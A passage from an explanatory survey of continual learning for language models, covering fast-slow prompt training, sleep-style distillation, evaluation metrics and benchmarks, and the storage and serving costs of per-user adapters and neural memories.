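In these runs the teacher was a frozen copy of the original model. When Ye and colleagues let the teacher change along with the student, accuracy on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, was 18.8 per cent, compared with 53.9 per cent with the frozen teacher, and training sometimes became unstable. A model that keeps learning for months can't use its original version as the teacher indefinitely, because that version would lack everything learned since. As a compromise, Shenfeld and colleagues used a teacher whose weights are a slowly moving average of the student's.

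### Fast prompts and slow weights

Another possibility is to leave part of what a model learns in text. Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, a paper at the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, call the model's parameters slow weights and its prompts fast "weights", although the prompts are ordinary instructions in words. Fast-slow training improves both in turn:

1. A prompt-improving program called GEPA tries the current prompts on a set of problems. GPT-5.2 reads the failed attempts and proposes small edits, and GEPA keeps four or eight prompts that do well on different problems.
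2. Reinforcement learning updates the model's weights for six steps, with the attempts at each problem divided among those prompts.
3. GEPA improves the prompts again, now using the updated model.

Tiwari and colleagues compared fast-slow training with reinforcement learning alone, mostly using Qwen3-8B. Fast-slow training reached the best accuracy of reinforcement learning alone in a third as many steps on two tasks, predicting the output of Python programs and finding the Wikipedia articles needed to check a claim. On mathematics, reinforcement learning alone needed 1.4 times as many steps as fast-slow training. The claim of up to three times the sample efficiency comes from these step counts. GEPA makes additional attempts, so the total number of attempts fell by less than the number of steps did, by 51 per cent on the first two tasks and 16 per cent on mathematics.

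At equal accuracy, the updated model had also drifted up to 70 per cent less from the original, as measured by KL divergence. On mathematics, the drift was about the same for both methods. Tiwari and colleagues connect lower drift with less forgetting, but their direct test of forgetting found no difference between the methods. They trained a model on fact-checking, Python and physics for 200 steps each, and its fact-checking accuracy stayed at 44 to 46 per cent with every method they compared.

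On the second task, Python, reinforcement learning alone raised accuracy from 18.5 to at most 21.1 per cent, while fast-slow training reached 39.8. Replaying old problems or penalising drift did not help reinforcement learning catch up. Patel's job requires a model to learn new skills as well as keep its old ones.

Much of what the model gained from fast-slow training stayed in the prompts. On the Python task, the trained weights scored 43.1 per cent with their prompts. Without them, the weights scored 25.1 per cent, below the 38.1 per cent that reinforcement learning alone reached without improved prompts. Tiwari and colleagues tried on-policy distillation to move the gains from the prompts into the weights. On the fact-checking task, this beat using the prompts alone but levelled off well below fast-slow training. They argue that a model with limited capacity shouldn't store every task-specific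 detail in its weights.

### The comparison with sleep

Several groups compare moving knowledge from context to weights with sleep. On a common account, the neocortex extracts general patterns during sleep from the day's experiences, which the hippocampus has stored. In *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026, first made public in September 2025), Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues apply this comparison to Hope, whose blocks update at different speeds. They say that Hope alone only postpones forgetting, because it passes knowledge to slower blocks without compressing it further, so the knowledge takes up as much of the model's capacity as before.

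In their method, the model "sleeps" whenever a fast block is due for an update that might overwrite something:

1. The program works out the update but doesn't apply it yet. The model as it stands becomes the teacher.
2. The student is the model with the update applied and a small set of new weights in the next slower block.
3. On-policy distillation trains only the new weights until the student behaves like the teacher. An extra reward encourages it to continue the teacher's texts as the teacher did.
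4. The program applies the update and clears any small sets of weights that earlier sleeps had added to the fast block.

A second stage, called "dreaming", resembles SEAL. The model writes practice texts, bringing in a randomly chosen part of the network to encourage unusual combinations of knowledge. The program keeps the texts that would change the weights most, plus a few random ones, and rewards those that improve a copy of the model on a test.

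Behrouz and colleagues tested the first stage alone on the three text-sorting tests from *Nested Learning*, and Hope with sleep was more accurate than ordinary Hope on all three. They also report beating Cartridges on long documents, a comparison the earlier paper left out. But they describe Cartridges as using an auxiliary model, whereas Eyuboglu and colleagues used the same frozen model throughout, so it is unclear how closely the baseline followed the original.

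The new weights in the slowest block have no slower block to move to, so they accumulate. Behrouz and colleagues suggest including these weights in the model from the start and activating them when needed, which limits how long the model can keep learning this way.

Some papers use "sleep" for something more modest. In *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026), a model makes several extra passes over recent text to refine a fast-changing memory before the text leaves its attention window. This helped it reason about text it could no longer see, in synthetic tasks and one mathematics benchmark. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) notes that such tests don't show whether the extra passes help models trained on web text adapt to new examples. Neither kind of test measures what the model retains a week later.

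The sleep analogy suggests a practical schedule for updates. A company could train on the day's conversations when computers are idle, then test the new weights before anyone uses them. The analogy is less helpful for deciding which parts of those conversations to train into the weights.

### Selection, contradictions and skills

In the experiments by Ye and colleagues, what went into the context mattered as much as how they distilled it. Putting the model's earlier problems and full solutions into its context lowered its accuracy on mathematics from 75.1 to 70.5 per cent, while putting in the lessons it had extracted from them raised accuracy to 77.4 per cent. Some lessons were wrong, such as one that described the holes in the game Frozen Lake as walls. In that game, choosing the best list of lessons instead of a random one raised the distilled model's score from 26.5 to 38.3, more than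 any difference between the training methods. But choosing the best list required 128 practice games with clear results, which conversations with clients don't have.

Selecting texts by how much they would change the weights, as in dreaming, doesn't require a score for each text. But a false statement or a joke can change the weights as much as an important correction. A passing remark can also be useful for a day and harmful afterwards. If a client asks for blue titles during a one-week campaign, the context shows when and why she asked, but distillation may leave the model with only a preference for blue.

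Contradictory instructions cause a related problem. Suppose a client wants short titles in March and long ones in July. A dated file can hold both instructions, and a model reading it can follow the later one. Once the March instruction has been trained into the weights, a July distillation has to override it wherever it applies, but training corrects the student only on the questions it practises. The prompt that Ye and colleagues used for mathematics lets the model describe a conflict with an earlier lesson and suggest a resolution. The older lesson stays in the list, and they did not test whether the resolution survives distillation. Cartridges avoid rewriting anything, but Eyuboglu and colleagues combined annual reports from different companies, which gave the model little to reconcile.

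Facts are the easiest thing to transfer, because a model with the right article in context usually answers correctly and so makes a good teacher for distillation. Skills are harder, because the model may perform poorly even with all the relevant text in context. If Patel's remark that a clip is dull doesn't lead the model to choose a better clip while the remark is in context, there is no better behaviour to distil.

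The gains in tool use and Frozen Lake show that distillation can transfer some skills, at least when the context already improves the model's performance. Repeating the process might improve a skill further, since each round would start from a better model. Tiwari and colleagues' distillation test gives limited support for this, because the student did better than the prompts alone before its performance levelled off. Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from ordinary user conversations to future work.

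## How would one tell that a deployed model has learned?

The proposals used different tests, so their results can't be ranked against one another. Lin and colleagues counted trivia answers, Tandon and colleagues measured how well a model predicted the rest of a book, and Ye and colleagues used a game about crossing a grid. Researchers on continual learning have standard scores for comparing methods, but a model that never learns anything can get a perfect mark on one of them.

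### The standard scores

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, defined three scores that researchers still use. A model learns T tasks one after another, and after each one the researchers test it on all T. Let R(i, j) be its accuracy on task j after it has learned task i, and b_j the accuracy of the untrained model on task j. Then

average accuracy = (1/T) Σ_j R(T, j)

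backward transfer = (1/(T − 1)) Σ_{j<T} [R(T, j) − R(j, j)]

forward transfer = (1/(T − 1)) Σ_{j>1} [R(j − 1, j) − b_j]

Average accuracy is the model's mean accuracy across all tasks after training ends. Backward transfer is the effect of later training on performance on earlier tasks, so a negative value means forgetting. Forward transfer is how much earlier training helps with a task the model has not yet trained on, as knowing Spanish helps with Italian.

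Backward transfer compares a task's final score with its score immediately after training on that task. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues thought this could hide part of the loss, so in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (2018) they defined forgetting as the drop from the model's best earlier score on the task. In their example, accuracy on task 1 is 70 per cent after the first task, then 80, 60 and 50 after the next three. Backward transfer gives a loss of 20 points, while their measure gives 30.

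Neither version shows whether the model learned anything. Suppose one model trains on task A and then task B, while a frozen model scores 50 per cent on both throughout.

| | A, after training on A | A, after training on B | B, after training on B | Average accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that trains | 80 | 60 | 80 | 70 | 20 |
| Frozen model | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The frozen model has a perfect forgetting score. Gupta and colleagues found a milder case with added memory layers, where one version forgot almost nothing because it had learned almost nothing. To catch this problem, Chaudhry and colleagues also measure intransigence, the inability to learn new tasks, as the gap between the model's score on a new task and that of a reference model trained on data from all the tasks together. If the reference model gets 85 on task B, intransigence is 5 points for the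 model that trains and 35 for the frozen one. Methods that strongly protect old tasks tend to forget little and learn little.

Average accuracy ranks the two models correctly here, but it reflects both learning and prior ability. A stronger frozen model that scored 75 on both tasks would beat the model that trains, 75 to 70, without having learned anything since its release. Learning can be measured only by comparing a model with the same model without its updates. If the model that trains also started at 50 on both tasks, it gained 10 points on A and 30 on B.

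*Incremental Learning with Maximum Entropy Regularization* (2019) describes two problems with measuring forgetting by subtracting one accuracy from another. A fall from 90% to 80% counts the same as a fall from 20% to 10%, although the second model has lost half its accuracy. The score also treats confusion between similar categories as forgetting, but an assistant that sometimes mixes up two clients' house styles may still know both.

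### What the scores leave out

For a deployed assistant, the simplest extra check is to clear the context window, start a new session and ask again. The tester also has to know where the lesson is stored, since an agent may have saved a note in a file while its weights stayed the same. For agents that keep old attempts in their context while their weights also change, *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) suggests testing the same updated weights with the old attempts present, replaced and removed.

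A model should also be able to use a fact it can recall. Suppose it trains on the sentence "Okafor has replaced Lindqvist as finance director." Asking who the finance director is tests recall. Asking what Okafor's job is tests the same fact in reverse, and a model trained on only one wording may fail to answer, as SEAL's experiments with raw passages showed. Asking who should now approve the invoices that Lindqvist used to sign requires the model to reason from the fact. Shenfeld and colleagues' indirect questions about natural disasters tested something similar, but most of the fact experiments described earlier tested recall.

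A model that knows all the relevant facts may still do the job badly. Tablan and colleagues cite published results on their banking tasks, where leading models solve about 25 per cent in a single attempt. The best models reach only about 40 per cent when the prompt already contains the documents each task depends on, so a perfect memory for those documents would still leave most of the tasks unsolved. The benchmark's main score also measures reliability, counting a task only if the agent solves it in all k attempts. An agent with an 80 per cent chance of solving each task on any attempt would score about 41 per cent when k is 4.

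A method can also look better or worse at preventing forgetting depending on how many examples of each task it trains on and how many times it sees them. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato complained in 2017 that most studies used a few tasks, many examples of each and several passes over the data. They preferred many tasks with few examples, each seen once, which is closer to how people learn. When they trained an ordinary network on 20 sets of rotated digits, backward transfer was −0.08 with one pass over each set and −0.40 with five.

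A model can also lose the ability to learn. A forgetting score won't detect this because it measures performance only on old tasks. In the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, reinforcement learning alone barely improved the model on its second task, although the model had kept its first skill. A test for this loss would compare how quickly a model learns its first, hundredth and thousandth tasks.

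The last comparison is with a frozen model given the same material and budget. In experiments by Tiwari and colleagues, improving the prompt without training the model raised its accuracy from 22.8 to 30.2 per cent at predicting the output of programs, and from 2.6 to 10.1 per cent at finding the articles needed to check a claim. A researcher who compared an updated model only with the original prompt would credit the weight updates with gains that a better prompt could have produced. When Tiwari and colleagues improved the prompt once and then trained the model with that prompt fixed, it scored about the same as a model trained without the improved prompt (41.5 against 41.4 per cent on programs, 19.3 against 19.7 on claims). Alternating between prompt improvement and training raised accuracy to 43.7 per cent on programs and 22.9 on claims.

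### Continual Learning Bench

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that compares a system with experience to the same system without it. Its six tasks are working in a codebase, monitoring radio signals, forecasting disease outbreaks, querying a database, playing poker and predicting sales. Each task is a sequence of related problems that share a hidden pattern, which a model can't know from pretraining but can discover as it goes. Two or three specialists in the field reviewed each task for realism.

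In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions about Amazon product reviews, with up to 15 exploratory queries for each. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. An agent that works this out early needs fewer queries later, and its score is the share of the query budget it saves. Halfway through, the table names and column formats change, so the agent also has to discard some of what it learned.

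Asawa and colleagues run each system twice on the same problems, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh each time. They then compute

normalised gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If a system scores 40 without experience and 55 with it, and the maximum is 100, its gain is 15 of the 60 points available, or 25 per cent. A strong model that learns nothing has a gain of zero. The table gives results for seven of the twelve systems tested.

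| How the system keeps its experience | Model | Normalised gain, % | Cost per run, US$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the context window | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 | 30.4 |
| Claude Code, with automatic compaction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 | 38.6 |
| Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 | 18.3 |
| Whole history in the context window | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 18.4 |
| Notepad that the model edits itself | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 | 31.5 |
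| Whole history in the context window | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4 | 7.6 |
| ACE, a playbook updated after each problem | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 | 62.8 |

The best system captured about a quarter of the available improvement. It learned clearly on sales and radio signals but hardly at all on the codebase, poker and disease tasks. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history works better than software built to manage memories. Most of their results fit this, but Mem0 matched the full history with GPT-5.4 at the same cost, and the margin of error for the full history was ±9.1 points. A common failure was to form a wrong belief early and keep it despite feedback that the answers were wrong.

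Every system in these tests had frozen weights, so the results measure how well the substitutes work and not how well the proposals do. Asawa and colleagues list this as a limitation and hope that others will submit weight-updating methods. The tasks are also short, at most 90 problems, which probably favours keeping everything in the context window, where six months of an editor's work would not fit.

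### Changed facts and unchanged ones

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) tested weight updates. It applied eight methods to Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, and gave each the same computing budget per stage. The methods included two that rewrite the prompt, ordinary fine-tuning, a form of self-distillation, GRPO and Cartridges. The baseline in most tests was the same model before any update.

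One of their tests checks whether learning new facts affects what a model knows about unchanged ones, a side effect that few of the proposals' own experiments looked for. The researchers compared four copies of Wikipedia made between November 2025 and February 2026, and collected 500 changed facts from each successive pair. The model learned each batch in turn, and the researchers also tested it on facts that had stayed the same throughout.

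Self-distillation did badly, with its F1 score on unchanged facts falling from about 0.30 after the first batch to 0.15 after the third. GEPA, which rewrites only the prompt, learned the most new facts, with an F1 of 0.18 on the first batch and 0.24 on the third. But its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 because GEPA had tuned the new instructions only on changed facts. GRPO did best among the weight updates. Its F1 on new facts averaged 1.6 points above the baseline without a matching loss on unchanged ones. Cartridges barely affected the unchanged facts, but learned no new ones on average.

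Harrington and colleagues call the failure to replace outdated beliefs "catastrophic memorizing". Methods that prevent forgetting can cause it, because holding a model close to its earlier behaviour also holds it to answers that are now wrong. One such method, self-distillation, did well where the old knowledge was still valid. When the model learned to use software tools, then to answer finance questions, then biology questions, self-distillation was the only method that ended at or above the starting score on all three. It also did well at predicting from company filings whether a share price would rise in the next 30 days, scoring about 62 per cent on later years against a baseline near 50, although fewer years remained to test at each step. GRPO got worse on that task, where share prices gave it a noisy reward.

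The ranking does not settle how good the proposals themselves are. Shenfeld and colleagues' teacher is given an expert's answer, whereas Harrington and colleagues used the model from the previous stage as the teacher, with no new information in its prompt. A teacher that still gives the old fact will pull the student back towards it, so the poor result on changed facts is little evidence about context distillation. Harrington and colleagues also chose a form of test-time training that resets after every input, so it could not have accumulated anything. They gave Cartridges and test-time training whole Wikipedia articles, and the other methods question-and-answer pairs. All the main comparisons used one fairly small model with its reasoning mode switched off.

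A fourth test used chains of actions in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. Ordinary fine-tuning on a stronger agent's successful attempts raised the small model's success rate from zero to 40 per cent on three-step chains, but only to 6.7 per cent on ten-step ones. The agent could see the whole conversation during a chain, so this tests the ability to complete long tasks more than memory across sessions.

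### Past attempts, weight updates or both

Mirtaheri and colleagues, mostly at Apple, came closest to comparing weight updates with notes on something like a job. Their 109 tasks, taken from four existing benchmarks, involved repairing bugs in one software library, managing files through a set of apps, measuring temperatures in a simulated laboratory, and correcting queries to a financial database. An agent using Qwen3.5-9B worked through each benchmark's tasks in five different orders.

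For each task, the experiment runs as follows:

1. The agent makes 16 attempts at the task, all with the same weights and context. The share that succeed is its score.
2. The benchmark's own checker grades each attempt and returns feedback, such as how many tests passed.
3. The system stores some attempts for the context window, updates a LoRA adapter, or does both. It may make further attempts at the same task, which don't count towards the score.
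4. The agent moves to the next task with whatever it has kept.

The agent's scored attempts at each task come before it practices that task, so any rise in the score must come from practice on earlier tasks. The baseline is the same agent with frozen weights and no stored attempts. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded. In the rows with stored attempts, the agent keeps one successful attempt per task until it reaches a fixed storage limit.

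| Method | Software library | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, nothing stored | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| Self-distillation only | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| GRPO only | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Stored attempts only | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Stored attempts and self-distillation | 35.2 | 76.8 | 50.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
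| Stored attempts and GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

The agent did better on new tasks with nothing in its context to help it, so the GRPO weight updates did produce learning that carried over. But storing old attempts worked much better on average, and adding GRPO to the best storage rule gained only about two more points, not much more than the uncertainty in the means. The case for updating weights was strongest on the database tasks, where GRPO alone slightly beat stored attempts alone. That set had twice as many tasks as the others.

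SDPO, the self-distillation method used here, is a form of context distillation. The teacher is a slowly updated copy of the model that is given a successful attempt at the same task or, if there is none, the feedback. Used alone, SDPO lowered the mean score, and the score on the apps fell by almost 13 points. Mirtaheri and colleagues hypothesize that a teacher that learns from its context may pass on the shortcuts that context encourages.

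An agent that had seen stored solutions from earlier attempts spent less time looking up how the apps or the software library worked, but it also checked its work less. On the database, it increasingly submitted queries without running them first. In one task, the agent had to split a $119 electricity bill among four people. An agent with stored attempts asked each roommate for $31.25 and submitted without checking. One that also had GRPO updates worked out the correct share, $29.75, and read back its three requests before finishing. Across the four sets, adding GRPO brought back some of this checking. Mirtaheri and colleagues say they have not shown that the extra checks caused the higher scores.

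The agent got far more feedback than an employee would, because it made at least 16 attempts at every task and a program graded each attempt. The comparison equalises the number of attempts but not the amount of computation, and the streams have only 21 to 44 tasks. Its main scores measure improvement on the job, not whether the model kept its general abilities.

### Longer streams and professional work

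Several other benchmarks present tasks in sequence. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) lists LifelongAgentBench (interdependent tasks in interactive environments), AgentCL (coding, research and reasoning), FutureSim (forecasting events as the news arrives) and SWE-Bench-CL (software repairs arranged by project). *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) has five streams of 100 subtasks, in which an agent writes and revises a library of skills. Its score is the difference in performance between working through a stream in order and doing each subtask independently.

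The tasks in *Continual Learning Exam* (CLE Team, 2026) are the most like a real job. More than 50 professionals wrote the 120 tasks, each a sequence of five assignments in the same role. In one, an agent maintains the design of a computer chip. It first lists missed bug fixes, then uses that list to diagnose a faulty counter, adapt the fixes, prepare a security review and write a notice to customers. Some tasks also require the agent to learn user preferences from earlier assignments, an ability that the proposals' experiments barely test.

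All the agents had frozen weights but kept their notes and skills from one task to the next. The best, Claude Code with Opus 5, completed 47.7 per cent of the assignments and finished all five assignments in 23.3 per cent of the ladders. The CLE Team compared allowing one submission per assignment with allowing two, with feedback after a failed first attempt. The second attempt raised completion by a median of 5.3 points, but this gain combines learning with the benefit of trying again. Strict marking may also lower completion. An agent must meet every criterion in an assignment, and there are about 27 on average. If the criteria were independent, an agent with a 97 per cent chance of meeting each would pass only about 44 per cent of the time. An agent that fails an assignment also fails every later one in that ladder.

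### What the proposals' own experiments covered

Asawa and colleagues say that researchers have usually tested such methods on language-modelling loss, inserting facts, or a new task with ready-made training and test sets. The table compares the main proposals against the five tests set out at the start. "Yes" means that the researchers tested the point, whether or not the method did well, and "Partly" means that they tested a narrower version of it.

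Every "yes" under skills and preferences is there because of skills, since none of the experiments described earlier taught a model one user's taste. The column on ordinary feedback has no "yes". The closest cases start from raw documents or the model's own attempts, rather than from a remark like Patel's about a dull clip.

| Proposal | Persists after the session | Ordinary feedback, no prepared data | Skills and preferences | Earlier abilities intact | Affordable for each user or job |
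|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time training layers | No | No | No | No | Partly: speed |
| Titans | No | No | No | No | Partly: speed |
| End-to-end test-time training | No | No | No | No | Partly: speed |
| Nested Learning (Hope) | No | No | Partly: translation, sorting texts | Partly: two languages in one context | Partly: speed |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Active Reading | Yes | Partly: raw documents | No | Yes | No |
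| SEAL | Partly: eight edits in a row | Partly: own training text, but set questions | Partly: a few puzzles | Partly: earlier passages only | Partly: time per edit |
| Cartridges | Yes, while loaded | Partly: raw documents | Partly: translation | Yes | Yes, per document |
| Self-distillation fine-tuning | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly: training time |
| On-policy context distillation | Yes | Partly: own attempts | Yes | Yes | No |
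| Fast-slow training | Yes, with its prompts | No | Yes | Yes | Partly: number of attempts |

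## What would it cost to give each user or task its own weights?

If a model learns Patel's taste in clips by changing its weights, those weights will differ from everyone else's, and somebody has to store, load and train them. Few of the experiments described so far measured the resources this would take, but engineers who serve fine-tuned models to many customers at once have measured much of it, mostly with LoRA adapters.

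### Why one shared model is cheap to serve

A model with eight billion weights at two bytes each takes up 16 gigabytes. To produce a token, the graphics processor has to read nearly all of those weights from its memory. If it can read 3.2 terabytes a second, one pass through the weights takes 5 milliseconds, so a single user gets at most 200 tokens a second, and the processor spends most of that time waiting for data. If 100 users' requests run together, the same pass produces a token for each of them, up to 20,000 tokens a second in all. The processor also has to read each request's stored keys and values, but most of the data read is still the weights.

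Running requests together like this is called batching. According to *InfiniLoRA* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), a processor needs tens to hundreds of simultaneous requests to work at full capacity while generating text. A single request can keep the processor busy while the model reads a prompt, because the model handles all the prompt's tokens at once.

If every user had a full copy of the model, a server could not process two users' requests in the same pass, and a million copies would take up 16 petabytes. *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) compared full copies with separate adapters on a shared model, using one processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The processor answered about 2 requests a second with five customised copies of Llama 7B, and 8 with one shared model and five adapters. With 100 full copies, it ran out of memory.

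### Adapters over a shared model

For a weight table with 4,096 rows and columns, the pair of thin tables described earlier holds about 131,000 numbers. An adapter that covers four weight tables of this size in each of 32 layers holds 16.8 million numbers, or about 34 megabytes at two bytes each. Adapters for a million users would take up 34 terabytes, which fits on a handful of large disks, and the shared model would add 16 gigabytes.

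Sheng and colleagues' system serves many adapters at once as follows:

1. It keeps every adapter in the server's main memory and copies to the graphics processor only those that the current batch needs.
2. It multiplies all the users' inputs by the shared table W in a single operation.
3. For each user separately, it multiplies the input by that user's own two thin tables.
4. It adds the two results.

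The third step needs less than one per cent as many multiplications as the second. But *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) points out that the third step cannot join the same batched operation, because each user's tables are different. How much time this step adds therefore depends on how well the software handles many small, separate jobs.

Sheng and colleagues found that serving many adapters slowed their system only slightly. Using small adapters for Llama 7B, it answered 8.05 requests a second with five adapters and 7.61 with 2,000. The rate stopped falling after about 100 adapters, because a batch holds a limited number of requests and the other adapters wait in main memory. However, their simulated traffic favoured popular adapters, and requests for the same adapter can share it. If each user had a personal adapter, a batch of requests from 128 people would need 128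 adapters.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRazor*, measured how much serving slows when a batch uses more adapters. With 256 requests at a time in vLLM, a widely used serving program, going from 8 different adapters to 128 raised the typical time per token from 22 to 49 milliseconds for a model with three billion weights, and from 36 to 80 milliseconds for one with seven billion.

Much of this delay came from the serving software, vLLM, which gave each adapter enough blocks of work on the processor for the whole batch. An adapter that served 10 of the 256 requests needed one block but was given 16. When Li and colleagues matched the number of blocks to each adapter's requests, the processor handled 2.3 to 2.4 times as many requests with 128 adapters.

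They gained more speed by switching off each adapter partway through the reply and letting the shared model finish. Together, the two changes made serving 2.6 to 3 times as fast, and accuracy fell by an average of 1.8 points on tests of mathematics, database queries, medicine and science. But when the smaller model dropped its adapter right after it read the prompt, its accuracy on science questions was only 52.6 per cent, compared with 90 per cent with the adapter on throughout. None of these tests involved a user's taste, and a shared model that finishes the reply could easily return to its usual style.

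Adapters are also much larger for some models. Many recent large models use a mixture of experts, in which each layer has many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few. An adapter that changes the experts needs separate tables for each one. Chen and colleagues report that an adapter 64 entries wide takes up 0.21 gigabytes for Llama 3 8B and 6.18 gigabytes for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts. A hundred gigabytes of memory would hold 474 of the first and 16 of the second. A provider could use narrower adapters or leave the experts unchanged, but each adapter would then store less.

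### Loading and caching

No processor can hold a million adapters, so most have to be stored somewhere slower until their users return. Chen and colleagues served 256 adapters of 1.69 gigabytes each for Mixtral 8x7B, another mixture-of-experts model. When the processors had room for only a small share of the adapters, the slowest 5 per cent of requests waited up to hundreds of seconds for a first token, against a target of a quarter of a second. They moved the adapters to a separate server, which does the adapter calculations and returns the results at every mixture-of-experts layer. This arrangement handled up to three times as many requests within the time limits.

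In *MinT*, Mind Lab (2026) built a much larger collection, with a million very small adapters, each one entry wide, for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights. It kept them in shared storage. A group of four processors could keep up to 550 of them in main memory and use 64 in one batch. With 64 adapters already loaded, the group always began replying within five seconds at two requests a second, but did so only 72 per cent of the time at four requests a second.

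Loading an adapter that isn't already in memory takes longer. When 16 missing adapters were needed at once, the system loaded them one after another, at about 1.4 seconds each, so the last user waited 23 seconds. Packing each adapter's 37,248 small tables into 672 larger ones made the loading step more than eight times as fast.

Newly trained adapters also slowed down users whose adapters were already loaded. In one test, about 5 per cent of those users' requests waited 24 seconds or more. Mind Lab solved this by loading new adapters in the background before making them available, which took almost seven minutes for 32 adapters. Training a new adapter for every user each night would make this delay routine.

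People tend to send an assistant several messages in a session, so a server that sends all of one person's messages to the same processors has to load that person's adapter only for the first message. *Predictive-LoRA* (2025) describes a system that forecasts which adapters people will need next and loads them early. With Llama 2 7B, it cut the typical loading delay from 68 to 22 milliseconds. Its forecasts were right 86 per cent of the time on average, and more often in office hours than on weekend evenings.

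Once loaded, an adapter can take up less memory than the notes it replaces. According to Chen and colleagues, the keys and values for 1,024 tokens of text take up 0.16 gigabytes in Llama 3 8B. Notes of 2,000 tokens would take up about 0.3 gigabytes, nine times as much as the 34-megabyte adapter.

### The training step

Training an adapter takes more storage than using one because the optimizer AdamW keeps two running averages for every weight it trains. If these are stored at the same precision as the weights, the storage per adapter rises from 34 megabytes to about 101, or 101 terabytes for a million users. Mind Lab's system leaves the frozen model on the processor and swaps in one adapter at a time, along with its averages and other training records.

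Several training runs can share a processor because each leaves it idle at times. Mind Lab ran three reinforcement learning jobs together on a model with four billion weights in 1,736 seconds, compared with 3,081 seconds one after another, without using more peak memory. Each adapter still needs the same computation, so sharing saves time only until the processor is always busy.

If updating one user's adapter each night took 30 seconds on one processor, about as long as the quickest SEAL edit, a million users would need about 350 processors running continuously. At a rental price of three dollars an hour per processor, each user would cost about 2.5 cents a night, or nine dollars a year. A company could include that in the price of a subscription but would struggle to absorb it in a free product.

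One edit a night is very little learning, though. At 30 seconds of training per paragraph, the 80,000 paragraphs that an editor might read in six months would cost about 2,000 dollars. That is far below an editor's salary, and training on many paragraphs at once would cost less. These figures exclude the cost of writing the training text and checking the result.

They also leave out what happens when the company releases a better model. An adapter works only with the weights it was trained with, and Mind Lab's system checks that the two match before loading an adapter. Replacing the shared model would make a million adapters useless. The company would have to keep every user's original training material and retrain every adapter, whereas a text file of notes would work with the new model immediately.

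### A neural memory for each user

An adapter doesn't change during a conversation, so a server can discard its copy and fetch it again later. A neural memory like the one in Titans changes as the model reads, so the server has to compute separate gradients for each user, keep the updated weights on the processor, and save them at the end of the session if the learning is to last.

The end-to-end method of Tandon and colleagues changes 88 million of a model's 760 million weights, which comes to 176 megabytes per user at two bytes each. Titans also keeps momentum, a running total with one number for every weight in the memory, so a Titans memory with 88 million weights would need 352 megabytes.

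If the changing weights made up the same share of an eight-billion-weight model, each user's copy would take up about 1.9 gigabytes, or 3.7 with momentum. Serving 100 users in one batch would then take 370 gigabytes for their memories alone, although the model itself fits on one 80-gigabyte processor. A company could halve what it stores between sessions by discarding the momentum, which mainly records recent surprises. Shrinking the memory would save more space, but it would hold less information.

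Memory layers might suit personal copies better. In principle, a server could share one table among all users and store for each only the slots that training had changed. Five hundred slots of 1,024 numbers each take up about one megabyte. A thousand facts would take up about a gigabyte if each changed a different 500 slots, though in practice many of the slots would overlap. Lin and colleagues did not test this arrangement.

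| What the company keeps for each user | Per user | For a million users |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy of an 8-billion-weight model | 16 GB | 16 PB |
| Adapter 16 entries wide | 34 MB | 34 TB |
| The same adapter with AdamW's averages | 101 MB | 101 TB |
| Adapter 64 entries wide for Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.2 GB | 6.2 PB |
| Neural memory for an 8-billion-weight model, with momentum | 3.7 GB | 3.7 PB |
| 500 changed slots in a memory layer | 1 MB | 1 TB |
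| 10,000 words of notes | 60 kB | 60 GB |

The resources needed for personal weights depend heavily on the method. Small adapters are practical with current software, at least for models without many experts. A compromise would be to give each organisation its own adapter. Ten thousand 34-megabyte adapters take up 340 gigabytes, which fits in the main memory of one large server.

### One shared model, updated from everyone's use

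A company can avoid these costs by keeping a single set of weights and updating it often. Cursor, which makes a code editor, does this with Tab, a feature that predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. The model runs whenever a user types or moves the cursor, more than 400 million times a day (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*). Cursor records whether users accept or ignore the suggestions and uses this data for reinforcement learning.

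In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If a user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the average score for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40 per cent chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10 per cent chance has an average reward of -0.15. Training on this reward teaches the model to make no suggestion when the chance of acceptance is below 25 per cent. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and what the model might suggest next.

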